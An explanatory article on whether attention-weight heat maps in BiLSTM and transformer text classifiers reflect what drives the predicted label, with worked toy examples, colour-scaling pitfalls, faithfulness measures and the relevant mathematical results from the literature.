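# Attention highlights in text classifiers: testing whether the highlighted words drive the label

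## How an attention classifier produces highlighted words

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text a label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review, or hateful or harmless for a social media post. Many classifiers contain an attention layer, which gives each word in the text a non-negative number called an attention weight. The weights in a text sum to 1. A few lines of code can then print the text with each word coloured according to its weight, with stronger colour for higher weights. Each coloured word is called a highlight, and the whole picture is called a heat map.

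People usually take the dark words to be the reason for the label. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*, wrote that attention "provides insight into which words and sentences contribute to the classification decision". Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, disputed this for classifiers built on recurrent networks. The long argument that followed is hard to understand without knowing what the attention weights multiply, which is easiest to see by taking one review through the whole computation.

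### One review, from words to label

The example review is "dull plot but superb acting", and its label can be positive or negative. The numbers are made up to keep the arithmetic short.

The program looks up each word in a table and replaces it with a list of numbers, the word vector x_t. Here t is the word's position in the text, from 1 to T, which is 5 for this review.

The word vectors then go through a BiLSTM, a recurrent network made of two LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), one reading the text from left to right and the other from right to left. Each LSTM takes in one word at a time and keeps a running memory. At every step, learned gates control how much of the old memory stays, how much of the new word enters and how much passes to the output. Joining the LSTMs' outputs at position t gives the hidden state h_t. The hidden state at "superb" therefore contains some information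 about "dull plot but" from one side and "acting" from the other. The attention layer weights these hidden states rather than the words themselves. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, make this one of their main objections to reading the weights as word importance.

For each hidden state the attention layer computes a score:

e_t = v · tanh(W h_t + b)

W is a matrix, b and v are vectors, and tanh maps each entry of its input into the range from −1 to 1. The dot multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Training adjusts W, b and v together with the rest of the network only to get the labels right, without any information about which words matter.

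A softmax turns the scores into weights:

α_t = exp(e_t) / (exp(e_1) + … + exp(e_T))

| t | Word | Hidden state h_t | Score e_t | Attention weight α_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dull | (−0.8, 0.3) | 1.2 | 0.22 |
| 2 | plot | (−0.4, 0.1) | 0.0 | 0.07 |
| 3 | but | (0.1, 0.5) | 0.4 | 0.10 |
| 4 | superb | (0.9, 0.2) | 2.0 | 0.49 |
| 5 | acting | (0.6, 0.1) | 0.6 | 0.12 |

For "superb", exp(2.0) is 7.39 and the five exponentials add up to 15.02, so its weight is 7.39 / 15.02 = 0.49. The layer then multiplies each hidden state by its weight and adds the results, c = α_1 h_1 + … + α_T h_T. Here the sum is c = (0.319, 0.233), and the rest of the classifier receives only this vector.

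The last step is a linear layer, p = σ(θ · c + β), where θ is a learned vector, β is a learned number, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) maps any number to a probability. With θ = (3, −1) and β = 0, the sum is 0.724 and the probability of "positive" is 0.673, so the classifier labels the review positive. With more than two labels, each label has its own θ and β, and a second softmax replaces σ.

A common variant scores with a dot product instead, e_t = q · h_t / √m, where q is the query vector and m is its dimension. In question answering, q comes from the question. Additive attention can also use a query, through an extra term W_q q inside the tanh. A single review has no question, and Bastings and Filippova note that q is then either another learned vector or absent.

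Real classifiers are larger. *Enhancing Game Review Sentiment Classification on Steam Platform with Attention-Based BiLSTM* (Oktarian, Luthfi and colleagues, 2026) used a vocabulary of 20,000 words, word vectors of 128 numbers, hidden states of 512 numbers, and reviews of at most 100 words. A classifier can also do without attention and average its hidden states instead. When Yang and colleagues tried this on a set of Yelp reviews from 2013, accuracy fell from 68.2% to 67.0%.

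### How weights become colours

Most displays show a word's attention weight by the strength of its background colour. *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025) compared background saturation with the brightness of the word itself and with a bar under each word. Every style also requires a decision about which weight gets the strongest highlight, and that decision matters more than it seems to.

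One option is a fixed colour range. DIANNA, a software library for explaining model outputs, uses −1 to 1 by default. On a long text, this makes attention weights almost invisible because each one is tiny. The film reviews that Jain and Wallace used average 179 tokens (words or punctuation marks), so evenly spread attention would give each token a weight of 0.0056.

The usual remedy is to divide every weight by the largest weight in the text. Suppose one word of a 179-word review has a weight of 0.02 and the other 178 share the rest equally, at about 0.0055 each. After scaling, that word has a strength of 1 and the others have 0.28. The reader sees one dark word among pale ones, even though the pale words hold 98% of the attention. The dark word would look the same if its weight were 0.95.

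Adding a threshold makes this worse. If the display leaves every word below half the maximum uncoloured, the same review has one highlighted word and 178 plain ones. Some displays also subtract the smallest weight before scaling, which can make attention look selective even when the text is short and its weights are nearly equal. Five words with weights 0.21, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.19 get highlight strengths of 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

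Colour scaling probably matters for the game-review classifier. Its parameter count, 4,929,027, exactly matches a two-layer BiLSTM with an attention layer of only 512 multipliers and one bias. With that layer, the paper's formula makes each score a single tanh, between −1 and 1. If the code follows the formula, no word can have more than e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of any other, and no weight in a 100-word review can exceed about 0.07. If a heat map of such a review showed a few words in full colour, it would be because of the scaling.

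The palette can mislead too. The script in *Visualize attention over text with background colors*, by the GitHub user ihsgnef, maps numbers between 0 and 1 to colours from dark red through white to dark blue. Raw attention weights near zero therefore appear dark red. The two colours also suggest evidence for and against a label, which attention weights cannot express.

Newer classifiers add a further step. In *An Explainable DistilBERT–BiLSTM–Attention Framework for Binary and Multi-Class Hate Speech Detection*, Zia and Malik (2026) feed a BiLSTM the output of DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model that splits text into word pieces. The attention layer weights these pieces, so anyone drawing a heat map has to combine their weights into one per word. If "unwatchable" splits into three pieces with weights 0.10, 0.06 and 0.08, the word gets 0.24 by adding, 0.10 by taking the largest and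 0.08 by averaging. An unsplit word with a weight of 0.12 is paler than "unwatchable" if the weights are added, but darker under the other two methods. Adding keeps the total at 1 but gives more weight to words that break into many pieces, which tend to be rare. DistilBERT also mixes information from the whole text into every piece before the BiLSTM does so again, which further weakens the link between a weight and its word.

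Classifiers for long documents often use two layers of attention weights. In the hierarchical attention network of Yang and colleagues, a recurrent network (a GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM) and an attention layer turn the words of each sentence into one vector. A second recurrent network and attention layer then turn the sentence vectors into a document vector. The word weights sum to 1 within each sentence, so they don't measure how much the sentence itself counted. The display marks each sentence in red by its weight p_s and each word in blue by √p_s · p_w, where p_w is the word's weight. The square root keeps words in unimportant sentences visible. Suppose two words each have half the attention of their sentence, and the sentences have weights 0.64 and 0.04. The words' shares of the document's attention are 0.32 and 0.02, a ratio of 16 to 1, but their blue highlights have strengths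 of 0.40 and 0.10, a ratio of 4 to 1.

### What a highlight can mean

Even with an honest colour scale, people take a dark word to mean quite different things.

At minimum, a highlight means that the attention layer gave that position a large weight. This is true of any correctly drawn heat map, so it needs no test. But the weight applies to the hidden state at that position, and the hidden state at "superb" also contains some information about "dull".

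Others assume the highlighted word is necessary, meaning that the label would have been different or at least less probable without it. Checking this requires removing the word and running the classifier again.

The highlighted words may instead be sufficient, meaning they would have produced the label without the rest of the text. Saha, Majumdar and Mitra (2022), in *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*, call a short excerpt with this property a rationale. Words can be sufficient without being necessary. In "superb acting, superb script, superb music", any one "superb" may be enough for a positive label, and the classifier could still produce that label with any one of them removed. In "not good", both words are necessary for a negative label, but neither may be enough on its own.

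Finally, attention weights have no sign, so they cannot show that a highlighted word pushed the output towards the label, although the highlight may suggest it. In the toy review, "dull" has the second-darkest colour under a positive label, but its hidden state pulls the output towards negative.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, point out that people who explain a decision with a heat map assume that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. A phrase like "not good" is therefore awkward for heat maps in general, because "not" changes what "good" contributes. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse these assumptions, but they treat heat maps as claims about relevance that experiments can test. They hold attention to the same standard as any other method, even though many researchers had considered it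 interpretable by design.

Jacovi and Goldberg also separate two easily confused qualities of an explanation. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it reflects what the model used to reach its output. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasoning that never took place, which Jacovi and Goldberg think may be the worst case. A heat map with "superb" in dark blue is plausible to anyone who reads English, but that alone is not evidence that it is faithful.

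They add that strict faithfulness is probably impossible, because any explanation simpler than the model loses something. They want faithfulness judged by degree, for a given model and task or for a given kind of input. Bastings and Filippova also want authors to state an explanation's goal and its user. A developer looking for a bug needs faithfulness, but someone who only wants to skim a long document faster may be well served by highlights that simply mark useful words.

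### How people use the heat maps now

Pretrained language models have partly replaced BiLSTM classifiers. In *SleepDepNet* (Kumar, Sangwan and Sharma, 2026), a BiLSTM with attention classified sleep quality from Reddit posts with 81% accuracy, compared with 88% for a fine-tuned BERT. But BiLSTMs take little compute and remain common, and papers from 2026 still present their attention weights as explanations.

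For a course project, Oktarian and colleagues drew heat maps of one positive and one negative game review. The strong colours fell on "stunning", "smooth" and "love" in the positive review and on "terrible", "crashes" and "boring" in the negative one, and they concluded that the pictures "confirmed the model's interpretability". This is evidence of plausibility from two reviews. The classifier was mediocre. Of the reviews it labelled negative, 51% were positive, and a reader would have no reason to suspect this from the two heat maps.

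Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *NLP-Based Review for Toxic Comment Detection Tailored to the Chinese Cyberspace*, draw a stronger conclusion from less evidence. They trained a BiLSTM with attention and plotted its attention weights for a single sarcastic comment about remarks with a "holier-than-thou aura". Most of the attention fell on the words for "holier-than-thou" and "aura". From this they infer that the model's "decision-making logic is highly consistent with human judgments", and they recommend adding heat maps to content moderators' screens. They observed that the highlights agree with human judgement, but they did not remove the metaphor to see whether the label changed. *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026), which computes a hate-speech classifier's attention with an extra recurrent layer, states directly that the attention "can be considered as the explainability of the decision".

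Zia and Malik's classifier has an attention layer, but they explain its labels with LIME rather than the attention weights. LIME alters the text many times and fits a simple model to the classifier's responses. *Explainable Multi-Modal Deep Learning for Recording-Level Classification of Respiratory Audio Signals* applies the same additive score to lung sounds and warns that the weights alone are not clinical explanations "without further validation".

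### Measures and datasets

Validation of that kind means changing something, or comparing two sets of numbers, and three measures do most of the work.

Total variation distance measures the difference between two outputs as half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, and it runs from 0 to 1. Swapping the weights of "dull" and "superb" in the toy review, while leaving the hidden states alone, changes the weighted sum to (−0.140, 0.260). The probability of "positive" falls from 0.673 to 0.336 and that of "negative" rises by the same amount, so the distance is ½ (0.337 + 0.337) = 0.337. The label also changes, which is called a decision flip. Flips are a coarser measure because they include small changes that cross 0.5, such as a move from 0.51 to 0.49 with a distance of only 0.02, but miss larger ones that don't, such as a move from 0.99 to 0.60.

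For two sets of attention weights, α and α′, researchers mostly use the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD(α, α′) = ½ KL(α ‖ m) + ½ KL(α′ ‖ m)

Here m is the average of α and α′, and KL(α ‖ m) is the sum over all positions of α_t · ln(α_t / m_t). After the swap, "dull" and "superb" both have an average weight of 0.355, and the other three words contribute nothing because their weights did not change. Each KL term is 0.22 · ln(0.22/0.355) + 0.49 · ln(0.49/0.355) = 0.053, so the divergence is also 0.053. The maximum is ln 2 ≈ 0.693, which occurs when no position has weight in both distributions. For the 179-word review with one dark word, the divergence from perfectly even weights is only about 0.002.

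Kendall rank correlation (τ) compares two orderings, typically words ranked by attention weight and the same words ranked by another measure of importance. It is the number of word pairs in the same order in both rankings, minus the number in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs, so it ranges from −1 to 1. Attention orders the toy review as superb, dull, acting, but, plot. If another measure gives dull, superb, acting, plot, but, then 8 of the 10 pairs agree and τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Swapping "but" and "plot" lowers τ as much as swapping "dull" and "superb", although hardly anyone would care about the order of "but" and "plot". Jain and Wallace concede that irrelevant words can lower τ in this way. With enough words in a text, even a weak correlation becomes statistically significant.

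Six datasets recur in this literature. The table lists the two-label versions used by Jain and Wallace, with the F1 score of their BiLSTM on each. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1.

| Dataset | Task | Average length in tokens | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (Stanford Sentiment Treebank) | Single sentences, positive or negative, without the neutral ones | 19 | 0.81 |
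| IMDB | Film reviews, positive or negative | 179 | 0.88 |
| AG News | News articles, world or business | 36 | 0.96 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Newsgroup posts, baseball or hockey | 115 | 0.94 |
| Diabetes | Hospital discharge summaries, with or without the diagnosis code for diabetes | 1,858 | 0.79 |
| Anemia | Discharge summaries of anemia patients, acute or chronic | 2,188 | 0.92 |

The two hospital tasks come from MIMIC-III, a database of electronic health records. Their texts are about a hundred times as long as an SST sentence. If attention were spread evenly over an average diabetes summary, each token would get a weight of 0.0005, and the heat map would look blank without rescaling.

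## Why a large weight can have little effect: the mathematics

Some algebra on the last layer shows exactly how much "dull" pushes the output towards negative in the toy review. It also shows when a large attention weight barely affects the output, which is common in BiLSTM classifiers.

### The output as a weighted average

The logit is the last layer's output before σ, z = θ · c + β, and the label is positive when it is above 0. Because the weights sum to 1, both θ and β can go inside the weighted sum that makes up c:

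z = α_1 (θ · h_1 + β) + … + α_T (θ · h_T + β)

Each bracket is a per-position score, s_t = θ · h_t + β, which is the logit the classifier would produce if all the attention were on position t. The actual logit is exactly the attention-weighted sum of these scores, z = Σ α_t s_t. *Staying True to Your Word* (Tutek and Šnajder, 2020) and *Understanding Attention for Text Classification* (Sun and Lu, 2020) both start from this decomposition.

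In the toy review, the per-position scores are −2.7 for "dull", −1.3 for "plot", −0.2 for "but", 2.5 for "superb" and 1.7 for "acting". Multiplying each score by its weight gives −0.594, −0.091, −0.020, 1.225 and 0.204, which add up to the 0.724 from before. A heat map shows α_t but not s_t, so readers can't tell the direction or size of a word's contribution. For example, "but" is darker than "plot", even though it moves the logit less than a quarter as much.

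*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) makes a related point about BERT, where each weight multiplies a vector whose length varies from word to word. Unlike s_t, this length has no sign. A word's frequency rank correlated strongly with the length of its vector (0.75) but hardly at all with its average attention weight (0.06). Common words have short vectors, so a large weight on one of them may add very little.

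The decomposition requires a linear layer that maps c directly to the output. If the classifier has a ReLU or tanh layer in between, z is no longer an average of per-position scores. In the hierarchical network of Yang and colleagues, the decomposition holds for the sentence weights but not for the word weights, because a second recurrent network comes after the word weights. With more than two labels, each label has its own set of scores, and the averaging works for the logits but not for the softmax probabilities.

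### How far new weights can move the output

Suppose other weights α′ replace α while the hidden states stay as they are. The logit then changes by Σ (α′_t − α_t) s_t. Some positions gain attention and others lose the same total amount, δ. This is the total variation distance, applied here to weights instead of outputs. The logit changes most when all the gains go to the highest score and all the losses come from the lowest, or the reverse, so

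|z′ − z| ≤ δ · (max s − min s)

Swapping the weights of "dull" and "superb" reaches this limit exactly. The swap moves 0.27 of the attention and the scores span 5.2, so the logit falls by 0.27 × 5.2 = 1.404, from 0.724 to −0.680.

Because z is a weighted average of the scores s_t, it must lie between the smallest and largest of them. If every s_t is negative, z is negative under any weights, so no redistribution of attention can flip the label. If some scores are positive and others negative, moving nearly all the attention to a position whose score has the opposite sign to z will flip the label. With several labels, no redistribution can change the prediction if the same label has the highest score at every position.

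Two invented classifiers reading "a dull film." show how much depends on the scores:

| Word | Score in A | Weight in A | Score in B | Weight in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | −2.1 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| dull | −2.4 | 0.08 | −4.0 | 0.60 |
| film | −2.2 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| . | −2.3 | 0.85 | 0.0 | 0.10 |
| **Logit** | **−2.30** | | **−2.35** | |
| **Logit with even weights** | **−2.25** | | **−0.93** | |

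Both classifiers give the review about a 9% probability of being positive. Classifier A's heat map highlights little besides the full stop, while B's looks sensible. Evening out the weights moves more attention in A (0.60) than in B (0.35), but A's logit changes by only 0.05, compared with 1.42 for B. A's probability of "positive" stays between 0.083 and 0.109 under any weights, so the large weight on the full stop does not determine the label. In B, changing the weights could flip the label, but barely, since putting all the attention on "film" would give a logit of 0.2.

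It is tempting to repair the heat map by colouring each word by α_t s_t. In A this would make things worse, because the full stop supplies 85% of the logit by that measure, although any other position would have supplied nearly the same amount in its place. A better measure is how fast the logit changes when one attention score e_t rises slightly:

∂z/∂e_t = α_t (s_t − z)

The slope is −0.001 for the full stop in A and −0.99 for "dull" in B. It depends on how far a position's score lies from the average. Training uses these same slopes to adjust the attention layer, so a text like A provides almost no signal about where the weight should go.

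This analysis holds the hidden states fixed. A word can still affect the label even when its attention weight has no effect. "Dull" may well be the reason for A's label, since removing it might change all the hidden states.

A similar result holds when the last layer is not linear. *How does Attention Affect the Model?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) notes that attention always produces a point in the convex hull of the hidden states, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. Moving an amount δ of attention therefore moves c by at most δ times the largest distance between two hidden states. If the hidden states nearly coincide, c barely moves, and only a very steep output layer could turn that small change into a different label.

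### Why BiLSTM classifiers resemble case A

If the attention layer worked on plain word vectors, the full stop would have the same score in every text. In a BiLSTM, its score can be strongly negative in bad reviews and strongly positive in good ones, because the hidden state at the full stop also carries information about "dull". Training rewards only the right label, and a network that copies information about the sentiment into every hidden state predicts the label at least as well as one that keeps that information only at "dull".

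Tutek and Šnajder argue that nothing in the task makes a hidden state keep information about its own word, and that an LSTM's gates are prone to losing it. To check, they collected up to a million vectors for 1,000 words before and after the BiLSTM and sorted each set into 1,000 clusters. They estimated the mutual information between the two sets of clusters, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. For frequent words, the ordinary hidden states had lost much of the information that identified their words. Mutual information was 2.32 on SST and 1.57 on 20 Newsgroups, compared with 5.06 and 4.35 when they added each word vector directly to its hidden state. They regard these higher values as close to the best obtainable.

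They also measured the per-position scores. For texts that the classifier labelled correctly, they put all the attention on one position at a time, recorded the resulting probability of the predicted label, and averaged over positions. A value of 0.5 would mean a typical position favours neither label. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues, 2020) instead uses a geometric measure called conicity, the average cosine similarity between a text's hidden states and their mean. Conicity is near 1 when the hidden states all point the same way. For the toy review, it is 0.39.

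| Dataset | Conicity of hidden states (Mohankumar and colleagues) | Conicity of random directions | Average per-position probability (Tutek and Šnajder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| IMDB | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.63 |
| AG News | – | – | 0.89 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Diabetes | 0.61 | 0.02 | – |
| Anemia | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.57 |

The probabilities come from unmodified BiLSTMs with additive attention, while the conicity values come from LSTMs, which Mohankumar and colleagues describe with equations for a single reading direction. Across their 14 datasets, which include question answering and paraphrase detection, conicity ranged from 0.43 to 0.77.

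The random baseline for conicity depends mostly on text length. T vectors at right angles to each other have a conicity of 1/√T, which is 0.23 for an average SST sentence and 0.02 for a hospital summary. The conicity of 0.46 on Anemia is therefore much further from chance than it looks. The gap is narrower for short texts. On two of the sentence-pair datasets, the baselines were 0.27 and 0.30, and the measured values were 0.56 and 0.59.

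Mohankumar and colleagues conclude that when the hidden states lie in a narrow cone, very different weights produce similar weighted sums and so similar outputs. They call this one potential reason for unfaithful attention, and they are right to hedge, because conicity does not depend on θ. The hidden states (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a conicity of 0.95, but with θ = (0, 4) and β = 0 their scores are 4 and −4, so the attention weights determine the label. Conversely, a hundred hidden states at right angles to each other can have a conicity of only 0.1 and still all have the same score, in which case the weights have no effect on the output.

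Diabetes seems to be a real example of the first kind. Its conicity is fairly high, but Tutek and Šnajder found that every change they made to the weights reduced the F1 score to 0, because a few tokens indicate the diagnosis almost by themselves.

The per-position probabilities are therefore more direct evidence, although they are averages too. The average of 0.89 on AG News could mean that every position gives 0.89, or that 78% of positions give 1 and the rest give a neutral 0.5. Tutek and Šnajder plot one SST sentence in which most positions nearly match the final probability. Based on a few other plots, they suspect this happens only when the classifier is confident.

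On IMDB and Anemia the averages are much closer to 0.5, so the weights should matter more there. As expected, making the weights equal lowered F1 by 10.0 points on IMDB and 21.6 on Anemia, compared with 2.3 on AG News. BiLSTM classifiers tend towards case A, but to very different degrees.

Extra layers seem to strengthen this effect. With three BiLSTM layers instead of one, the drop in performance from using even weights shrank from 2.8 points to 0.7 on SST and from 10.0 to 1.2 on IMDB. Tutek and Šnajder call these results preliminary, but they fit the idea that each layer spreads information about the label a little further across the words.

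Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) show in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* that attention over a single text has the form of a gating unit, a component that scales each input by a factor computed from the inputs themselves. They infer from this that the weights do not reflect the model's reasoning. That doesn't follow, because Case B is also a gating unit and its weights matter a great deal.

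Vashishth and colleagues' comparison with two-text tasks is more useful. In SNLI, the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They describe a basic model that encodes the two sentences separately and passes on only a weighted sum of the first sentence's hidden states, so the second sentence can affect the output only through the weights. When they trained and tested this model with equal weights, accuracy fell from 75.7% to 33.9%, about what guessing among three labels would give. A review classifier doesn't depend on the weights in this way, because every hidden state can already contain the answer.

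### Which words training favours

Sun and Lu explain why heat maps so often highlight "superb" and "terrible" even though the weights can have little effect. They track the attention scores through training, using the dot-product score with an adjustable scaling factor λ in place of √m.

The slope α_t (s_t − z) largely determines how training changes the attention scores. A training step raises the attention score wherever s_t is above the average z in a positive review, and wherever s_t is below z in a negative one. Words that occur mainly in positive reviews develop high per-position scores, and words that occur mainly in negative reviews develop low ones, so both gain attention in the reviews where they mainly occur. Neutral words gain none, so words typical of either class end up with higher attention scores than neutral words, as readers of heat maps would hope.

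The derivation depends on strong assumptions. The attention layer works directly on word vectors, so each word has the same attention score and the same per-position score wherever it appears. Every word is clearly positive, clearly negative or evenly spread, and the data are balanced and symmetric. Training is close to a local minimum, and λ is neither too small nor too large.

Sun and Lu tested what happens when λ is too large or too small. Their update formula contains another term, which depends on q · θ and pushes the attention scores of positive and negative words in opposite directions. A large λ makes this term dominate. On SST with λ = 10, both positive and negative words generally had higher attention scores than neutral ones. With λ = 100, positive words had lower scores than neutral ones, yet accuracy only fell from 82.2% to 81.2%. The large λ had made the weights nearly even,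 and the classifier relied on the average of its per-position scores. Good accuracy therefore doesn't show that the weights are meaningful. With λ = 0.001, the analysis of the per-position scores also breaks down, and accuracy on SST fell to 55.3%.

A BiLSTM breaks the first assumption because a word's score then depends on the text around it. The hidden state at a neutral word can also carry the polarity of a neighbouring word, so training need not give the neighbour more attention. Sun and Lu also trained versions with an LSTM, but the derivation does not cover those versions.

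Even where the theory holds, it concerns attention scores rather than weights. Sun and Lu found that in the short text "is this progress", the word "progress" received most of the attention, although all three words had negative attention scores. This can happen because softmax makes the weights sum to 1 however low the scores are. With scores of −1.2, −1.0 and −0.3, for example, the last word gets 53% of the attention. In a text with no informative words, a highlight may therefore only mark the least uninformative one.

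Later theory has made this picture more rigorous for simpler models. In *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025) study one attention layer with trained word vectors and a fixed output vector. After one training step, each word vector shifts along the output vector in proportion to how much more often the word occurs under one label than the other. They then freeze the word vectors and train the query. If the query's direction converges, the attention layer eventually selects every word that occurs under only one label.

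That second result requires each text to contain exactly one such word, with all its other words perfectly balanced between the labels. Even then, the layer may also select some irrelevant words unless a further condition holds. The theorem also requires word vectors with more than 10^89 dimensions for ten texts of ten words each. However, Wu and colleagues saw similar patterns in a two-layer attention model trained on IMDB and Yelp, so the tendency is probably more general than the proof. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (2025) derives how the query aligns with an informative direction within a few training steps, also for a single attention layer and idealised data.

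None of these proofs covers recurrent networks. *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns* (2021) covers LSTMs but gives a rougher account, in which the model learns early in training what individual words indicate from simple co-occurrence, and this then guides its attention. That would explain why the weights often correlate with other measures of importance in ordinary training, but this tendency may not hold for a particular text.

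### Attention beside gradient scores and LIME

Attention weights often disagree with other measures of importance, and the reason can be derived for one simple model. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, analyse a transformer classifier with one attention layer and a linear output. They give formulas for LIME and for gradient scores, which measure how fast the output changes with a word's input vector.

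With one attention head, and in the notation used here, the gradient for the word at position t is

α_t · (slope of s_t) + α_t (s_t − z) · (slope of e_t)

where both slopes are with respect to the word vector x_t. The first term covers the word's effect on its own score, and the second its effect on how much attention it gets. Both contain α_t, so some correlation between attention and gradient scores is built in. Both also contain something a heat map lacks, namely what the last layer does with the position.

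The LIME coefficient of a word is approximately

1.5 · (α_t s_t − α°_t s°_t)

Here α°_t and s°_t are the weight and score of the placeholder that LIME puts in the word's position when it removes the word. If s_t = 0, the first product is 0, however large the word's weight. If the word and the placeholder have the same product of weight and score, the coefficient is close to 0, so the coefficient depends on the choice of placeholder.

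Lopardo and colleagues show one review in which every method marked "questionable" as important, but only LIME and gradient times input (the gradient multiplied by the word vector) marked it as negative. "Popular" had the highest attention weight, but no other method ranked it first. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradient and perturbation methods give more useful explanations than attention weights. The formulas for their model support this, at least in that the other methods take the last layer into account.

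The LIME formula assumes that the text is long, that no word occurs twice, and that the exponentials exp(e_t) vary only within fixed limits. In a long text, those limits leave each word only a tiny share of the attention, so the formula does not cover an attention weight of 0.85 on a single position. In tests on IMDB, the formula came close to LIME's actual output even with repeated words, but it would fail on a text made of a few words repeated many times.

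The gradient formula has no such conditions, but it does depend on each word affecting only its own position. In a BiLSTM, x_t affects every hidden state, and the gradient becomes a sum over all positions u:

Σ_u [α_u · (slope of s_u) + α_u (s_u − z) · (slope of e_u)]

α_t is now only one of many weights in the sum. In case A, "dull" could have a weight of 0.08 and still have the largest gradient score in the text, because the hidden state at the full stop depends on it. Deep transformers also mix positions. Lopardo and colleagues trained one with six layers and compared LIME with the average attention in its first layer for a single negative review. The correlation was −0.42, or 0.67 when they ignored the signs. One review is not enough to show whether the relationship holds in deeper models.

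### Attention and mutual information

Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, asked whether the most attended hidden states are also the most informative about the model's output. Their conclusion is more favorable to attention-based explanations, particularly for BiLSTMs with additive attention.

For each text, they ranked the hidden states by attention weight. They then pooled the top-ranked states across the test set, did the same for the second-ranked states and so on, and estimated the mutual information between each pool and the output. They compared the ranking by attention with the ranking by mutual information, using a version of Kendall's τ that counts mismatches near the top more heavily. BiLSTMs with additive attention averaged 0.92 over 11 datasets, close to perfect agreement. Across all the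 encoders they tried, additive attention averaged 0.80 and dot-product attention 0.45.

The attention layer seems to learn this by itself. When Wen and colleagues froze the hidden states and retrained only the attention layer, the agreement stayed the same or improved. When they held the attention fixed and retrained everything else, the agreement fell on every dataset, including by 0.71 on SST.

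These results are compatible with case A. Kendall's τ uses only the order of the mutual information values, so it can be high even when all the pools are almost equally informative. The pools also mix thousands of texts, so a pattern across them may not hold for any one text's heat map. The estimates depend on sorting hidden states into 50 to 200 clusters and binary outputs into 5. Wen and colleagues report that the agreement breaks down when the weights are close together, as most of them are in a long review.

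Wen and colleagues repeated the analysis on models trained to keep the original outputs while making the attention as different as possible. On AG News, the new weights had a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.664 from the old ones, close to the maximum, yet τ fell by only 0.05. They take this as a sign of robustness. It is also a problem for anyone reading the heat maps, because two sets of highlights that barely overlap had almost the same τ.

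Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they connected the output only to the hidden states, not to the input words. In case A, the full stop's hidden state could be both the most attended and the most informative because the BiLSTM had copied information about "dull" into it.

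## Spikes on single words and changes between training runs

Some heat maps show one dark word among pale ones only because the display rescales tiny weights. In others, the attention layer has put most of its weight on one word. Softmax turns moderate differences between attention scores into spikes like these, and retraining the same classifier can move a spike to a different word.

### From score gaps to spikes

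The ratio of two attention weights is α_t / α_u = exp(e_t − e_u), so only the gaps between scores matter. If one word scores g above all the others, and the others are level, its weight in a text of T words is

α = exp(g) / (exp(g) + T − 1)

| Score gap g | 20 words | 200 words | 2,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 51% | 9.2% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 89% | 43% | 6.9% |
| 8 | 99% | 94% | 60% |

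If one word in a text of T words scores g higher than the rest, and the rest score equally, it gets half the attention when g = ln(T − 1). That gap is 2.9 for 20 words and 7.6 for 2,000. A gap of 5 therefore gives the word 89% of the attention in a 20-word SST sentence but only 7% in a 2,000-word hospital summary. A heat map scaled to the largest weight hides this difference because the gap looks the same in both cases.

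Weights near one half are the most sensitive to changes in the scores. In the 20-word text, lowering the score gap from 3 to 2 cuts the top word's weight from 51% to 28%, and raising it to 4 lifts the weight to 74%. Two training runs with fairly similar scores can therefore produce quite different highlights.

In additive attention, the tanh keeps the gap between any two words' scores below twice the sum of the absolute values in v, so attention can spike strongly on one word only if that sum is large enough.

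### Why training widens the gaps

In a positive review, moving more attention to the position with the highest per-position score always raises the logit and slightly lowers the training loss, however much attention that position already has. *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* (Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues, 2023) proves what follows from this when the word vectors and the linear output layer stay fixed and gradient descent trains only the query vector q.

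Under their conditions, q grows without limit while its direction settles on a max-margin one. For a query of a given length, this direction maximizes the smallest lead of the selected positions over their competitors across the training texts. As q grows, all the leads grow in proportion, and in the limit one position in each text has all the attention.

The final weight then doesn't measure how much better the selected position is. A position with a per-position score of 2.5 eventually gets all the attention whether the other position scores 2.4 or −2.5, although the choice between 2.5 and 2.4 hardly affects the output. The selected position also depends on where q starts. If q starts close enough to the right direction and is already long enough, it can settle on a position that scores higher than its closest competitors but isn't the best in the text. Two runs could therefore end with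 all their attention on different words even if the rest of the model were identical.

The theorems apply only partly to a BiLSTM. They allow the vectors that determine the scores to differ from the vectors that attention averages, so an additive attention layer fits them if v is treated as the query and everything else, including the BiLSTM, is frozen. In ordinary training, everything changes at once. For joint training of the query and the output layer, Tarzanagh and colleagues analyse the best solutions under gradually looser limits on parameter size, and leave gradient descent as an open problem. Their results also require a single query that can give the selected position the highest score in every text, and they describe training that continues forever. Their test on real data used a vision transformer trained on small images for 400 epochs (passes through the data), and its attention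 became more concentrated as the attention parameters grew.

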